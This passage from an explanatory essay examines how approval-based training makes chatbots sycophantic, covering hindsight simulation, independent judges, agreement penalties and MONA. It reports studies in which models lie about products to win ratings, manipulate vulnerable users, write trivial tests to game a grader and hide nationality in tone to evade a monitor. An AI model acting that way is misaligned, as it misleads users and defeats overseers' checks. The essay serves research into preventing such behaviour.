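The cap doesn't limit A's in a seminar of five, so small courses remain the easiest place to get one. Five excellent students who chose the same demanding seminar could all get A's, but one would still have the lowest percentile rank. Without some link between courses, nobody can tell last place in that seminar from last place in an easy course.

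From 2004, Princeton's guideline was that A-range grades should make up less than 35% of grades in each department's undergraduate courses. The faculty dropped the target in 2014, after a committee concluded that people too often mistook it for a quota and that it made students feel they were competing for scarce A's. Wellesley's limit on average grades did lower grades, but it also left the affected departments with fewer students.

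Princeton's main objection, the strain of competition, wouldn't apply to chatbot answers. A developer could allow each rater to give the top score to at most a fifth of answers, which would keep scores from piling up at the top of the scale. But if raters like flattery, flattering answers will still get more of the top scores. The universities' experience is therefore useful evidence on how to contain leniency, but it provides little evidence about influence on raters.

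### What a ranking cannot show

If both answers in the first table got worse by one point, to 2.0 and 2.4, the better one would still win 60% of comparisons. A leaderboard would likewise look the same from one year to the next if every model on it declined equally.

This matters less for training than for deciding whether a model is good enough to release, because Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set the first item's score to 0 and measure the others relative to it.

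Adding a fixed opponent gives the ranking such a reference point. If raters also compare new answers with a calibration item of quality 3.0, the better answer's win rate against it falls from 60% to 35% when its quality drops from 3.4 to 2.4, so the developer can see the decline. But flattery that raised the answer's apparent quality by 0.6 would bring the win rate back to 50% and hide most of the decline.

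The calibration item has to be close in quality to the answers being judged. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that their method works only when the differences are small enough for people to disagree, because a unanimous result doesn't show how large the difference is. If new answers beat the calibration item every time, the developer can't tell a small further improvement from a large one, or notice a modest decline. This is another kind of ceiling effect, which developers can remedy by adding stronger calibration items as models improve.

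Another option is to combine comparisons with ratings. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, then fixed their positions on the 1–5 scale using a few paintings as anchors, chosen because the experts largely agreed on their scores. Two ways of calculating the final scores gave nearly identical results with these anchors and diverged considerably without them. For approval, however, the ratings would let leniency affect the scores again. If raters in June score the anchors a point higher than raters did in January, every answer placed on that scale gains a point.

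Even with a reference point, the winner of a comparison may be unacceptable. Two chatbots might both recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the one that explains it more kindly would win. According to genai4a11's online guide *Chatbot Arena*, visitors to the Arena site can vote that both answers are bad. This vote shows that neither answer is acceptable, which a ranking can't show, but that information is lost if the analyst counts the vote as a tie. Arena now inserts comparisons into ordinary chats and discards those in which users skip the vote, so every remaining comparison has a winner.

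A developer who relies on comparisons could keep this information by asking raters a second question after each comparison, such as whether the user could safely act on the chosen answer. The share of "no" replies would rise if every answer got worse. But raters would still have to notice the problem, and a confident or flattering answer makes that less likely.

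## Whether approval can be collected where the AI cannot influence it

Calibration items and rankings don't remove the effect of flattery, because raters judge an answer that has already flattered them. Other remedies change who judges, when they judge and what they know at the time, to keep the AI from influencing the judgment and being rewarded for it in training.

### Judging an answer after its consequences

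People often rate an AI's advice before they know how it will turn out, so their rating depends on a prediction that the AI helped to form. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators the outcome before asking for their judgment. A language model simulates the outcome, because waiting for the real one would be slow and might harm people.

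The two kinds of rating are averages over different predictions:

foresight rating = average value of the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating = average value of the outcomes the simulator predicts.

A chatbot can increase a foresight rating by making the user too optimistic, but it can't increase a hindsight rating this way if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

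Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a television with 8K would be worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying one without 8K is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that a model has 8K and the user is 90% sure this is true, the user expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The truth would lead to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once the user learns that the television lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1. If feedback came from a simulation of this outcome that wrongly reported 8K in 20% of cases, the lie would still average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The lie would score higher than the truth only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

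Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three options, while the user had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the user, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations.

In one shopping experiment, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true value to users was −0.71. Training on hindsight judgments raised the true value to 0.18. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the true value was still 0.12, so using a less accurate simulator reduced the benefit only slightly.

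The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
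| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers who would return the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who asked for approval at the end of the conversation would have missed the difference. This is strong evidence that delayed judgment can expose false claims, but weaker evidence about training on human judgments, because an AI judged both chatbots' conversations during training. The chatbots also gave prepared replies, and each purchase had a clear right answer.

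Many conversations have no such answer. If a chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still think so a month later. Evaluators in RLHS also remember the conversation, so a compliment could improve their rating even after they see the outcome. Training on hindsight only slightly reduced sycophancy on a separate test of how much answers changed with the user's stated preferences. The score was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate judgments and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

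It can also miss what people lose by doing nothing. People in the experiment who didn't buy were told nothing more, so they couldn't find out that they had passed up a suitable product. A chatbot could exploit this by talking users out of decisions that might end badly, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to discourage bookings. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals all the relevant information, which should make this harder to exploit.

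The right delay depends on how slowly consequences appear. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and R is the range of possible rewards per step, then stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A purchase may need only one step, but career advice could require waiting for years or using a simulator that can predict what would happen in that time.

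### Asking someone the AI has not flattered

A judge who didn't write the prompt has less reason to reward a compliment to the person who did. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture, but have not tested, that independent judges would reward sycophancy less, because a user with a mistaken belief will naturally favour an answer that agrees with it.

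Suppose 30% of people hold a certain misconception. When an answer agrees with the misconception, they prefer that answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time because it seems kinder to the user.

| Who judges | How often the agreeing answer wins | Its reward advantage in a Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| The users who hold the misconception | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random people, 30% of whom hold it | 52% | 0.08 |
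| Random people, if 50% held it | 60% | 0.41 |

Independent judges remove most of the advantage in the second row, but they remove less of it when the misconception is common. They don't remove the advantage gained from a confident tone or a neat layout that appeals to everyone.

Yu and Rau's participants read about strangers' conflicts and seemed less impressed by flattery than Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, who discussed their own problems. That gives the idea some support, but the two experiments used different chatbots and asked different questions. A better test would have the user and a stranger answer the same question about the same conversation.

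The stranger would know less about the problem, though. They can't tell whether code ran on the user's computer, or whether a suggested email would annoy the user's boss. They may also miss an error that the AI has hidden, and would then overrate the work just as the user did.

Showing an outside judge the AI's reasoning may not help. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad, the reasoning most noticeably justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. A judge who read such reasoning could come across a persuasive excuse for bad advice.

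Judges also have to be paid, while users give feedback for free and reveal preferences that a stranger wouldn't know. But Williams and colleagues note that some users might deliberately reward harmful answers, which a developer can prevent more easily with judges it has chosen.

A developer could combine the two by having users report facts and outsiders give the score. For a coding question, the user would say whether the code ran, and a programmer would use that report to judge the answer. This would limit the effect of flattery on the score without losing what only the user knows. It wouldn't work as well for emotional support, where the main fact to report is how the user feels.

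### Keeping ratings private from a system trained on them

On the freelance marketplace, employers were more critical in private than in public. A private form could also get more candid ratings of chatbots, especially if people are polite when the chatbot itself asks for a rating. But an AI trained on private ratings automatically adjusts to them, unlike a freelancer who never sees theirs.

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users without seeing any individual rating, because the ratings shape its behaviour through training. The simulated therapy chatbot recognised the 2% of users who were manipulable by their backgrounds, so hiding each user's name or score from it would not have helped.

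Ratings are usefully private from the AI only if the developer keeps them out of training. The developer can then use them as an audit. If approval rises in the training data but stays flat in the private ratings, the rise is suspect. Employers' private scores for freelancers also rose once they began to affect the freelancers' prospects, which is another reason to make sure that audit ratings have no consequences for whoever is being rated.

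Complete separation is difficult because developers want to act on the results of an audit. If a developer releases whichever of eight versions has the best private ratings, the choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about those ratings, which is very little compared with training on a million of them. But a developer who keeps changing the AI until the audit looks good is slowly optimising for the audit, and would need fresh questions and raters.

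Even a completely private rating can be inflated, because a rater who believes a flattering answer may sincerely approve of it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have believed such answers.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer could instead leave the judgments as they are and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a user states or implies a false belief and the answer agrees:

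corrected reward = reward − λ · (1 if the answer agrees, otherwise 0).

They choose λ so that training doesn't make agreement more common than it was in the original model. With β used as before, where a smaller value allows stronger training, the right penalty for a given prompt is

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀)).

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its corrections. Among models that agree no more often than the original, the resulting model is the closest to the one that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty is therefore meant to preserve everything else the model learned in training.

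Suppose 30% of answers agree with a false belief, each earns 0.2 extra reward, and β is 0.1. Then m₁/m₀ = e², so the penalty λ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which cancels the extra reward. The share of agreeing answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%.

The penalty controls how often the model agrees but not how persuasively. Suppose again that corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1, and one in ten is very persuasive and scores 0.4. The formula gives m₁ ≈ 5.79 and m₀ = 1, so λ ≈ 0.18. Agreement stays at 30%, but very persuasive answers now make up 94% of agreeing answers, up from 10%. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every agreeing answer, so training still favours the most persuasive ones.

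The method also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect agreement reliably. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting it with an AI judge, a small trained model or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal numbers. They warn that any such detector will be noisy and that a chatbot trained against it may learn to exploit its errors. An answer can support a false belief without saying the user is right, by including only the facts that favor it.

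Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. The paper cites earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy, but it does not test its own correction in a full training run.

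The correction doesn't remove sycophancy that the original model had, or praise and warmth that involve no false belief. It also can't settle disputes where nobody knows who is right. Applying it to every prompt would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who were correct.

### Removing the reward for preparing the rater

An AI's earlier actions can also raise the approval it gets later. Suppose a chatbot can start a task at once, which earns an approval score of 0.6, or first warn the user that the task is almost impossible, which earns 0.5. After the warning, an ordinary result seems impressive and earns 0.9 instead of 0.6. Training on the whole conversation favours the warning, because the total is 1.4 with it and 1.2 without it.

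Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step separately. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the rewards from later steps with an overseer's estimate of how useful the current step will be:

ordinary reward for a step = reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA reward for a step = reward now + the overseer's estimate of future usefulness.

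In the example, the warning earns less reward than starting work unless the overseer thinks it is worth at least 0.1 more. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

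Another experiment used simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in this data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

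The problem returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the rewrite if the copy made the correct decision. The model being trained hid nationality in the tone again, and the copy responded to it.

This result conflicts with the case for hindsight. Liang and colleagues want judges to see outcomes so that the AI can't mislead them about the future. Farquhar and colleagues object that an AI rewarded for outcomes can learn to produce them in ways the overseer doesn't understand or want. They would keep foresight and use other methods to address sycophancy.

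Both concerns seem justified, but they apply to different tasks. When someone buys a television, its resolution is easy to check and the chatbot can't change it, so hindsight is the better evidence. Hindsight is riskier when the AI acts over many steps and can influence the people or systems that produce the outcome. A simulated user who has listened to the chatbot may be one such system.

MONA would do little about ordinary flattery. A single answer that flatters the user can earn approval immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve this. Even under their theoretical result, the AI still has an incentive to influence how the overseer judges the current step. Letting the AI explain why its step is a good idea could make this worse.

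Much RLHF already scores one answer at a time, so MONA would matter more for chatbots trained on whole conversations and for systems that carry out long tasks. Its protection depends on how the developer defines a step. If a ten-message conversation counts as one step, the chatbot can still use the first nine messages to prepare the user for a request for approval.

The drawback of MONA is that the AI may miss good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor their current systems more closely before resorting to MONA, which they presented as preparation for much more capable systems.

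### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to let users choose between personalities and to let more people test models before release.

In its longer account in May, OpenAI also said it would treat personality problems, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and consider a trial phase for users who volunteered. These changes bring in third-party judgment, since experts can overrule the approval of ordinary users.

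By August, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, according to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). None of these three posts explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight that has in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. This resembles the agreement penalty, although the card doesn't present it as an application of that theory.

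| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users. The reduction in live use is more convincing because it comes from real conversations, but the company measured it itself and called it preliminary. If it used similar graders for training and testing, both figures could miss sycophancy that the graders don't detect.

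The essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing obvious sycophancy is a large short-term improvement, but argues that training against it may eventually teach models to hide it. The published figures can't settle this, because detected sycophancy would fall whether models became less sycophantic or only hid it better.

In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini still often gave wrong answers after repeated pushback, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared. The tests used a different model and different questions from OpenAI's, so they don't contradict OpenAI's figures. They also can't show what effect giving more weight to long-term satisfaction had.

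Approval is also still used in training. GPT-5 launched with a router that chose which model should answer, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users' preference rates and measured correctness. A router trained this way could learn to send people to the model they like more, even if no model became more flattering.

### Long-term satisfaction and attachment

Long-term satisfaction should reveal failed advice better than a quick thumbs-up does, but the delay also gives people time to become attached to the AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagement ratings and sadness at parting moved in opposite directions, so a developer could conclude that warmth was losing its appeal or becoming more valuable, depending on which question it asked.

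OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That interpretation is reasonable for someone who uses it to write code, but less reliable for someone who returns because they feel lonely without it. OpenAI also says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, but neither return visits nor time spent is enough alone to distinguish usefulness from attachment.

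OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance, which it describes in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* from October 2025. The addendum also describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted in sensitive conversations. But because these tests grade the chatbot's responses, they can't show whether a particular user has become dependent on it.

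A developer could test whether higher approval reflects better help by asking users for a goal before they start, such as finishing a job application or seeing friends more often, and checking later whether they achieved it. The developer would record the goal outside the conversation so the chatbot couldn't replace it with an easier one. Users would be randomly assigned to a warm or plain version of the chatbot. If the warm version's users were more satisfied and returned more often but made no more progress toward their goals, their extra approval would be poor evidence of better help.

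This test wouldn't settle whether the chatbot helps people who want only company. The developer would still have to decide whether it has helped a user who is happy with it but sees friends less often.
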